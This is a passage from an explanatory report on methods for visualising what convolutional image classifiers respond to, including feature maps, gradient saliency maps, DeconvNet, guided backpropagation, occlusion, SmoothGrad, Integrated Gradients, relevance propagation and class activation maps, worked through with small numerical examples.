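# Visualising what convolutional networks respond to: activation maps, saliency maps and deconvolution

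## Convolutional networks, feature maps and heatmaps

A convolutional neural network, used mostly for images, slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, over its input. Successive layers of filters turn the pixels of a photograph into numbers that represent edges, then shapes and parts of objects, and finally into one score per class. Convolutional networks became the standard tool of computer vision, though newer designs such as transformers have since replaced them in some uses.

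A convolutional image classifier returns a label and a probability, such as "rooster, 0.97", but does not show which parts of the photograph led to that result. Since about 2013, researchers have devised many ways to visualise the computation, usually as a heatmap that marks some parts of the image as more important than others. "Important" has several meanings here, and much of the confusion about heatmaps comes from mixing them up.

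### One image through a small network

Take an image of 6 rows and 8 columns, with 1 for white and 0 for black, in which the middle four columns are black. Every row then reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. (The image and the first filter come from a textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*. The later stages are inventions to keep the arithmetic small.)

Convolution lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then the filter moves one pixel along and the sum starts again. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, which is zero here. With the filter [1, −1] the result is each pixel minus its right-hand neighbour, so every row becomes 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The 1 sits where white turns to black and the −1 where black turns back to white. (Strictly this is cross-correlation, since a mathematician's convolution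 flips the filter first. Training finds the weights either way, so the outputs come out the same.)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *v*), then replaces every negative number with zero, so the row becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. The whole 6 × 7 grid of such values is a feature map. A second filter, [−1, 1], gives a feature map with the rows 0 0 0 0 0 1 0, which are nonzero only at the right-hand edge. A filter together with the feature map it produces is a channel, and the output of a layer is a stack of channels.

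Max-pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The 6 × 7 maps become 3 × 3 (the leftover column is dropped). Each row is 1 0 0 in the first channel and 0 0 1 in the second. The maps still show the edges, but their positions are less exact.

Global average pooling replaces each map by its mean, which is 3/9 = 1/3 for both channels. Call the two means *a* and *b*. Suppose the network has two classes: "bar", a dark stripe with two edges, and "step", a change from white to black with no way back. Each class score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the means:

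$$S_{\text{bar}} = 3a + 3b = 2, \qquad S_{\text{step}} = 6a - 6b = 0.$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probability of "bar" is $e^2/(e^2+e^0) \approx 0.88$.

Real networks are much larger, and they differ in how they get from the last feature maps to the class scores. Older designs use dense layers, in which every value of every map has its own weight for every output. In VGG-11, one such network, the first dense layer alone is a 25,088 × 4,096 matrix that takes up almost 400 MB, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed replacing dense layers with global average pooling, which has no weights. They compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test error was 11.59% with a dense layer, 10.88% with a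 dense layer and dropout (randomly switching units off during training), and 10.41% with global average pooling. For heatmaps, this gain in accuracy matters less than the fact that global average pooling keeps each channel separate until the last step, whereas a dense layer mixes positions and channels together.

The chapter *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* in *Deep Learning with Python* uses a small network that distinguishes cats from dogs. From a 180 × 180 colour photograph, the first layer produces 32 channels of 178 × 178 values, and after five convolutions and four poolings there are 512 channels of 7 × 7. Beyond the first layer, each filter spans all the channels of the layer below, except in grouped convolutions, which split the channels into separate sets. In the second layer, a 3 × 3 filter over 32 channels has 288 weights and a bias, so the layer's 64 filters have 18,496 parameters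 in total.

### Receptive fields, gradients and the coarse grid

A second example from Dive into Deep Learning shows which pixels can affect a value, and by how much. Convolving the image *X* with the filter *K* gives *Y*:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}19&25\\37&43\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 19 is 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4. Its receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, is the block of four pixels at the top left. A second layer that sums the four entries of *Y* gives a single value, *z* = 124, whose receptive field is the whole image.

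The gradient of *z* with respect to a pixel is the change in *z* per unit of change in that pixel, for very small changes and with all other pixels fixed. Raise the centre pixel from 4 to 4.1 and the entries of *Y* go up by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so *z* goes up by 0.6 and the gradient there is 6. Doing this for all nine pixels gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial X}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\2&6&4\\2&5&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

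Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes every gradient in a single backward pass, so there is no need to change pixels one by one. A ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input in the forward pass was positive, and a max-pooling step passes it back only to the position that held the maximum.

The centre pixel has the largest gradient partly because it lies under all four positions of the filter, while each corner lies under one. The same effect occurs in deep networks. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) set the gradient of one central output to 1 and ran it back to the input, where it formed a bell-shaped blob around the centre. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, that the blob's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers,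 while the nominal receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. So as a network gets deeper, the pixels that matter to a unit fill a smaller share of its nominal receptive field.

Pooling has the opposite effect on precision. Each 2 × 2 pooling doubles the distance in the image between neighbouring cells of the map. Four of them turn a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid, and one cell then stands for 16 × 16 pixels. But a cell's value depends on far more than its own square. For a network with a single path, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field as

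$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer *l* and $s_i$ the step, or stride, of each earlier layer. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used network with thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions, this comes to 196 pixels. The final pooling brings it to the 212 that Araujo and colleagues list. A bright cell on a late map therefore gives the rough centre of what the network responded to, with no outline. In ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, the figure is 483 pixels, more than the width of a 224-pixel image. Stretching a 14 × 14 heatmap smoothly over a photograph hides all this, because the interpolation adds no information.

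### Feature maps shown as they are

The simplest way to visualise a network's responses is to run an image through it and draw each channel's feature map at some layer as a small picture. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, draws a whole network this way. In the cat-and-dog network, one first-layer channel is active along diagonal edges in a photograph of a cat. Maps from deeper layers carry less information about how this particular cat looks and more about its class.

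A raw feature map shows where a channel is active, but not whether later layers use that activity. In the bar-and-step network, activity in the second channel's bright column raises the score for "bar" and lowers the score for "step", but the map looks the same whichever class is being scored. A third channel with a weight of zero for both classes could be brighter than the other two without affecting either score. The plotting code in Deep Learning with Python also rescales each channel by its own mean and spread, so a barely active channel can look as bright as a strongly active one.

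The network of Lin and colleagues is a special case because its last layer has exactly one feature map per class. The mean of each map is the score for its class, so no later weights can change what the map represents. They displayed the top 10% of activations for some CIFAR-10 test images and found that the strongest were in the correct class's map, roughly where the object was, although training had used only class labels. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few example images judged by eye. In most networks, many channels have no class of their own, so a class activation map adds up the feature maps with weights that depend on the class.

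Papers use these terms differently. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses "activation map" for a feature map. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) lists relevance maps, attribution maps, saliency maps, sensitivity maps and activation heatmaps as names for much the same thing, and notes that "saliency" can mean either the gradient method or the resulting map. In this report, "heatmap" is the general term. "Activation map" means a feature map, the raw output of one channel, and "saliency map" means a heatmap made from the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

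### Three questions for a heatmap

People use heatmaps to find out what a channel responds to, where in the image the evidence for a class lies, and which pixels would change the score. One image can have a different answer to each of these questions. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar distinction between the signal (the part of the input that caused the response), the attribution (how much each part contributed to the output) and the function (how the network computes its output, which the gradient describes).

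The 3 × 3 example is enough to separate evidence from sensitivity. The largest gradient, 6, belongs to the centre pixel, so a small change there moves *z* the most. To see where the 124 came from, multiply each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\6&24&20\\12&35&24\end{pmatrix}.$$

These numbers add up to 124, and the largest belongs to the pixel below the centre. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, show that the sum works out this way for any ReLU network without biases. They consider a feature relevant if it is present in the image and the model reacts to it. The gradient alone measures only the reaction. In their words, a viewer can use it to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but probably wanted to know "what makes this image a car?"

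In photographs, the pixels that a gradient heatmap marks can differ widely from the evidence for the class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a correctly classified picture of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A gradient heatmap can mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score.

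Finding what a channel responds to is a separate problem, as Kindermans and colleagues show with a model that has two inputs. The quantity of interest, *y*, appears only in the first input, and the same disturbance is added to both. The best filter is [1, −1], which subtracts out the disturbance. If *y* is 0.5 and the disturbance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. The gradient gives both inputs weights of equal size, though the second contains only the disturbance. It therefore describes correctly how the model works but gives a wrong picture of what the model detects.

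### Faithfulness

A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it marks what the network's output depends on. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For images, *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses nearly the same definition and adds that a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which nobody could take in at a glance. Any readable heatmap leaves something out, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

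Agreement with human judgement is a poor test of whether a heatmap shows what drove a network's decision. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap marks the water. A heatmap that covers the hull would please a viewer more and score better against a hand-drawn outline of the boat. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes this point about overlap scores, which measure how well a map locates the object, not what drove the decision. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to spot the errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. They want the same scrutiny for models with a built-in explanation, because the interpretability of these models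 is only a claim until someone tests it.

Sharpness is no better as a guide. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that raw gradient maps are typically noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick. Yet these maps show exactly which small pixel changes would affect the score. Conversely, Mohamed and colleagues report that some of the most visually appealing methods are unreliable and amount to simple edge detectors.

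Every heatmap method is limited by giving each pixel one number, which assumes that the parts of an image contribute independently. Suppose a score depends on two edges and falls to zero if either is deleted. Each edge then seems to deserve full credit, and the credits add up to twice the score. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, but decline to endorse it.

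There is also no ground truth for judging whether a heatmap is faithful to the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this an open question for deep networks and suggests that researchers stop claiming faithfulness until it is settled. That seems too strict, because a test can expose a bad heatmap even if it can't certify a good one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validation as open because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

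## Tracing a response back to pixels: deconvolution, gradients and guided backpropagation

A raw feature map does not show which pattern of pixels activated a channel. First-layer filters apply directly to the pixels, so they can be viewed as small images. A filter in a later layer may span hundreds of channels and cannot be viewed this way. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed this by running the network backwards from one activation to the pixels. They did this with a deconvolutional network, which Zeiler had earlier used to learn features without labels. Here it does no learning and is used only to probe a trained network.

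### DeconvNet step by step

The method, DeconvNet for short, starts with an ordinary forward pass. Along the way, every max-pooling step records which position in each block held the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The user then picks one activation in one layer, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and repeats three operations for each layer on the way down:

1. *Unpool.* Put each value back in the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
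2. *Rectify.* Replace negative values with zero, because the feature maps of the forward pass contain no negative values either.
3. *Filter.* Convolve the result with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The bar-and-step network is small enough to do this by hand. The top-left value of the first channel's pooled map is 1, and it came from a 2 × 2 block whose rows are both 0 1. The two 1s tie for the maximum. Assuming the network kept the upper one, the switch recorded row 1, column 2. Unpooling puts the 1 back there and leaves the rest of the 6 × 7 map at zero. Without the switch, the 1 could have come from any of the four positions. Rectifying changes nothing, since no value is negative. In the forward pass, the filter [1, −1] computed this value as pixel 2 minus pixel 3, so the backward step puts 1 on pixel 2 and −1 on pixel 3. The top row of the picture is then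 0 1 −1 0 0 0 0 0, with a bright pixel beside a dark one at the left edge of the bar.

For a photograph, the result looks like a small piece of the original, with each part weighted by how much it contributed to the activation. In the 2014 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus say a general shortcoming of the method is that it shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer.

### What the pictures showed

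Zeiler and Fergus studied an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel in a random selection, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, projected each one back to pixels and printed the projections beside the matching image patches.

Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in the third responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Fourth-layer patterns were more specific to particular classes, with dog faces in one channel and birds' legs in another. The fifth layer responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections picked out the grass in the background of each. Projections made at intervals during training showed that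 the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to find faults in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters held very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns that arise from sampling an image too sparsely, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They cut the first filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. Top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes, fell to 16.5% on the validation images, compared with 18.2% published for a single AlexNet and 18.1% for their own copy.

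That is a gain of 1.7 percentage points on the published figure, and it is still one of the clearest cases of a visualisation leading to a better network. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fix, because the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers three to five. AlexNet's connections in those layers were sparse because its designers had split it across two graphics cards. Finding the aliasing in the second layer required DeconvNet, but the first-layer filters can be inspected directly.

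### Covering parts of the image

A classifier might recognise an object from its surroundings. To check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These probabilities form an occlusion map, which has low values where the square covered something the classifier relied on.

One of the three examples is a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face, and if the ball is still visible, the top prediction becomes "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest fifth-layer channel responds to text on the car, but the class probability depends most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest channel responds to faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depends on the dog. So even the most active channel in a layer can be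 a poor guide to what the classification depends on.

The same experiment also tested DeconvNet. When the square covered the region shown in a channel's projection, that channel's activity fell steeply. This is better evidence than a picture that looks right, because measuring the drop involves no backward pass, but it comes from a handful of images.

The 2013 version of the paper adds a test of whether the network responds consistently to the same part of different dogs. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs, masked the same part in each, such as the left eye, and compared the resulting changes in the features across dogs. Their score counts disagreements in the signs of the changes, so a lower score means a more consistent effect. At the fifth layer it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random regions. At the seventh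 layer the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073), perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

Occlusion is slow because moving the square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes several hundred forward passes. The result also depends on the size and colour of the square. The gradient avoids both drawbacks, but it measures only the effect of very small changes to the pixels.

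### The gradient of a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly. If the score of class *c* is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image *I*, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A convolutional network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

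$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The weights *w* are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and they differ from image to image. In a ReLU network with max-pooling, the approximation is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling maximum moves to another position, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

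A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The saliency map keeps the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|,$$

where *k* runs over the colour channels. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore gets 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues computed ten such maps per photograph, on shifted and mirrored crops, and averaged them.

Taking the magnitudes of the gradients discards their signs, and whether that helps depends on the data. *SmoothGrad* points out that handwritten digits in a standard dataset are always white on black, so a positive gradient there counts in favour of the class. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, which reverses the sign without changing the class, and magnitudes gave clearer maps. A few pixels also have much larger gradients than the rest. Unless the plotting code caps them, for instance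 at the 99th percentile, the map can look almost entirely black.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient layer by layer and showed that they are nearly the same computation, although one is meant to reverse the network and the other to measure sensitivity. Below, $X_n$ is the input of layer *n*, *f* is the activity of the chosen unit, and $R_n$ is DeconvNet's reconstruction of $X_n$.

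For a convolution $X_{n+1} = X_n \star K_n$, the gradient with respect to the input is the gradient from above convolved with the flipped filter $\widehat{K}_n$. DeconvNet does exactly this:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n, \qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \widehat{K}_n.$$

For max-pooling, the gradient goes only to the position that held the maximum, which is what a switch records. That leaves the ReLU:

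$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0), \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0).$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The gradient keeps a signal where the forward input was positive, while DeconvNet keeps it where the backward signal itself is positive. (DeconvNet also skips contrast normalisation, a step in AlexNet that rescales responses across channels, but this has little effect on the pictures.)

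Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, requires both conditions. For four units, the rules give the following:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

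Unit 2 was off for this image, so a tiny change in its input would not have affected the result. Its gradient is therefore zero, yet DeconvNet passes on the full signal of 2. Unit 3 was on and was lowering the activation under study. Its gradient is −1, which the other two rules set to zero.

Of the three methods, only the gradient is the derivative of a function. Zeiler and Fergus chose their deconvolution rule for how its pictures looked. According to a footnote in the 2014 version of their paper, they also tried the mask from the forward pass, which amounts to the gradient rule, but the pictures were much less clear.

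That clarity has a price. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with two inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), so raising $x_2$ lowers the output. But the signal passed back to the ReLU of $x_2$ is negative, and both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. They give (1, 0) here and would assign zero to $x_2$ at every other input, so a user who relied on either map would conclude that $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

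### Networks without switches

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary, not to improve heatmaps. They found that max-pooling is unnecessary, because a convolution of stride 2 shrinks the map just as well. On CIFAR-10, their largest design had an error of 9.74% with pooling and 9.08% without, though the version without pooling had slightly more parameters. A similar network for ImageNet, with twelve convolutional layers, had a wrong top prediction for 41.2% of images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, which had six times as many parameters.

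DeconvNet's backward pass depends on the photograph only through the pooling switches, because its convolutions are the same for every image and its ReLU rule ignores the forward input. A network without pooling has no switches, so the method produces the same picture of a given unit for every photograph. This works well in the first three layers, where each unit responds to more or less one pattern. Units in higher layers respond to many different-looking inputs, which no single picture can represent, and there the method produced no recognisable structure.

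Guided backpropagation restores the dependence on the photograph by using the record of which ReLUs were on in place of the switches. The plain gradient uses this record too, but it also passes back negative signals from units that lower the activation. Blocking those signals gave sharper pictures.

To compare the methods on equal terms, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with 2 × 2 max-pooling, which gave the methods switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. They noted that DeconvNet may have been at a disadvantage because the network had never trained with pooling. They therefore repeated the comparison on a version of AlexNet trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures, though both comparisons judged the methods by how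 the pictures looked.

### How much of the picture comes from the chosen unit?

Every backward pass of this kind depends on the unit that the user picks and on a record of the forward pass. For DeconvNet, the record is the switches. For the gradient and guided backpropagation, it also includes the ReLU masks, which mark the units that were on. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the unit or the record determines the picture. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the record fixed and changed the unit, using first the most active unit, then another at random, then a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deepest layers, whether they used DeconvNet, the gradient or a hybrid close to guided backpropagation.

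Zeiler and Fergus meant a DeconvNet picture to show what one unit responds to, but most of what it shows comes from the photograph, through its switches. The unit still affects the picture indirectly, because the user chose a photograph that excites it. The finding that some channel responds to dog faces still stands, since nine photographs of dog faces would be evidence of that without any backward pass. The grass example is less secure, because the patches had little in common and the interpretation depends on the projections alone.

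The gradient does depend on the class, as a matter of mathematics, but the dependence can vanish on the way to the picture. In the bar-and-step network, the gradient of the "bar" score is, in every row where it isn't zero,

$$0 \quad \tfrac13 \quad -\tfrac13 \quad 0 \quad 0 \quad -\tfrac13 \quad \tfrac13 \quad 0,$$

and for "step" it is

$$0 \quad \tfrac23 \quad -\tfrac23 \quad 0 \quad 0 \quad \tfrac23 \quad -\tfrac23 \quad 0.$$

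The right-hand edge is evidence for "bar" and against "step", but the two heatmaps become identical when we take magnitudes and scale each map to its own maximum. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw something similar in photographs. Gradient maps highlighted the main object the network had detected, whichever class the user asked about. In the deepest layers, DeconvNet's response was spread almost evenly over the image, so it didn't pick out even the main object.

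Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight variants of the backward pass to see what each part of the record contributes. They combined two ways of unpooling (to the recorded position, or always to the centre of the block) with four ways of reversing the ReLU (the gradient rule, the DeconvNet rule, both, or neither). The backward ReLU made the most difference to sharpness. The object's edges disappeared when it was left out, but the object was recognisable with it even when every value went to the centre of its block. The ReLU masks had the second-largest effect on sharpness, and the pooling switches had the smallest.

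The order is different when the switches and masks are ranked by how much information they hold about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct an image from AlexNet's output together with the switches, the masks or both. With the switches alone, the reconstruction error was 36% lower than with the masks alone. Adding the masks to the switches cut it by another 15%. The switches therefore preserve much of the image's layout, though they hold only positions, not brightness values. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phase of a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different strength and position. Randomising the strengths but keeping the positions leaves the edges of the original visible.

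Their pictures come from a few images, and their DeconvNet results were less sharp than the published ones. They suspected the difference arose because Zeiler and Fergus had used a modified AlexNet, but they could not get a copy of it. Later researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones and found that some of these maps hardly changed.

### Averaging the gradient, or replacing it

Guided backpropagation cleans up the gradient by changing the backward pass. The other main remedy for noise, in the division that *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) uses, is to leave the backward pass alone and add noise to the image. SmoothGrad makes *n* copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages their gradient maps:

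$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

*SmoothGrad* averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. The idea is that gradients fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, because nothing in training makes them smooth. In one example, the gradient at a single pixel changed markedly between two photographs that look identical, even though the network classified every image between them correctly. The paper recommends noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports that the maps hardly change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than raw gradients. In the paper's own comparison, guided backpropagation gave even sharper maps, but it was prone to fail on plain backgrounds and was the worst method at telling apart two classes in one image.

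The averaging also means that the map shows how the score responds on average near the image, rather than at the image itself. Some of the noisy samples are not valid images, because noise can make a black pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise to such invalid samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%. A clearer map also doesn't establish what the network used. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the raw gradient for a bowl of ramen resembles the afterimage of the sun, while SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. The network may recognise soup bowls by chopsticks, but the map alone can't confirm it.

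Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation, where a feature matters so much that a little more or less of it makes no difference. Take $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although *x* is the whole reason why the output is 1. The remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

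$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the two-input network above they are 1.5 and −0.5, so they include the effect of $x_2$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations bring the sum within 5% of the difference in outputs.

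The baseline causes difficulty because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever the image matches it. Against a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it. The straight path is also a choice. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. An older rule from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. They also argued that their method is the only one of its type to satisfy a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and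 they prove uniqueness again from four different sets of axioms.

Layer-wise relevance propagation does without gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value, call it relevance and hand it down layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Unit *j* splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass:

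$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

A unit with a relevance of 2 and contributions of 3 and −1 passes down 3 and −1. In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. The values passed down can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, then $z_j$ is 0.1 and the same unit passes down 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which shrinks these values but loses some relevance. With ε = 0.9, the unit passes down 6 and −5.8, which total 0.2 instead of 2. The other, the αβ-rule, divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user set the weight of each group. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses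 of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines the two, with ε for the dense layer and αβ for the convolutions, and colours tissue red or blue according to whether it counts for or against a class.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance depends partly on how the network is built, not only on what it computes. In the two-input network above, subtracting the 1 inside the first ReLU instead leaves the output unchanged for every input, yet the relevance scores in their comparison change. This is a fault if the aim is to find which inputs the output depends on, because the answer should be the same for both networks. Someone studying the internal computation might expect the answers to differ.

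### An image that maximises the score

All these methods need a photograph to explain. Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient without one, to generate an image that the network scores as highly as possible for a class:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2.$$

The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It begins with an image of zeros, which represents the average training image. At each step it computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, subtracts $2\lambda I$ for the penalty and moves the image slightly in the resulting direction. At the end it adds the average training image back. The penalty discourages large pixel values, which can raise the score on their own. In the bar-and-step network, for example, which has no biases, doubling every pixel doubles both scores.

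Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability, because a class's probability also rises when the other classes' scores fall. In the small network, pushing the "step" score from 0 down to −2 raises the probability of "bar" from 0.88 to 0.98, though the image is no more like a bar than before. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less distinct.

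The images from their ImageNet network show several aspects of a class at once and belong to no particular photograph. For a linear score, the synthetic image is $I = w/2\lambda$, a scaled copy of the weights, so it contains the same information as the saliency map. In a deep network the two differ because the gradient changes with the image. The method also avoids the problem that Mahendran and Vedaldi found in DeconvNet. Its search does not start from a photograph chosen to excite the unit, and the switches and masks change during the search, so they can't carry over the outline of an existing picture.

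The search for a synthetic image finds only a local optimum, which depends on the starting point. Zeiler and Fergus had already criticised an earlier version of the technique for needing careful initialisation and giving no information about a unit's invariances, the range of inputs that excite it equally. They intended their nine projections per channel to show that range.

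## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The methods above carry a signal back through the whole network to the pixels. A class activation map goes back only to the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to parts of objects and few steps remain before the class score. In some networks, those steps are simple enough that the score splits exactly into one contribution per position in that layer.

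### Splitting the score by position

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end as the bar-and-step network does, with global average pooling and one linear layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel *k*'s feature map at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* for the number of positions in the map, and $w_k^c$ for the weight between channel *k* and class *c*. The class score is

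$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c.$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over the channels first gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) + b_c, \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Its mean plus the bias is the class score, so each position contributes exactly $M_c(i,j)/Z$. The bias belongs to no position, and Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it has little or no effect on accuracy. (They also add up each feature map instead of averaging it, which changes only the scale.)

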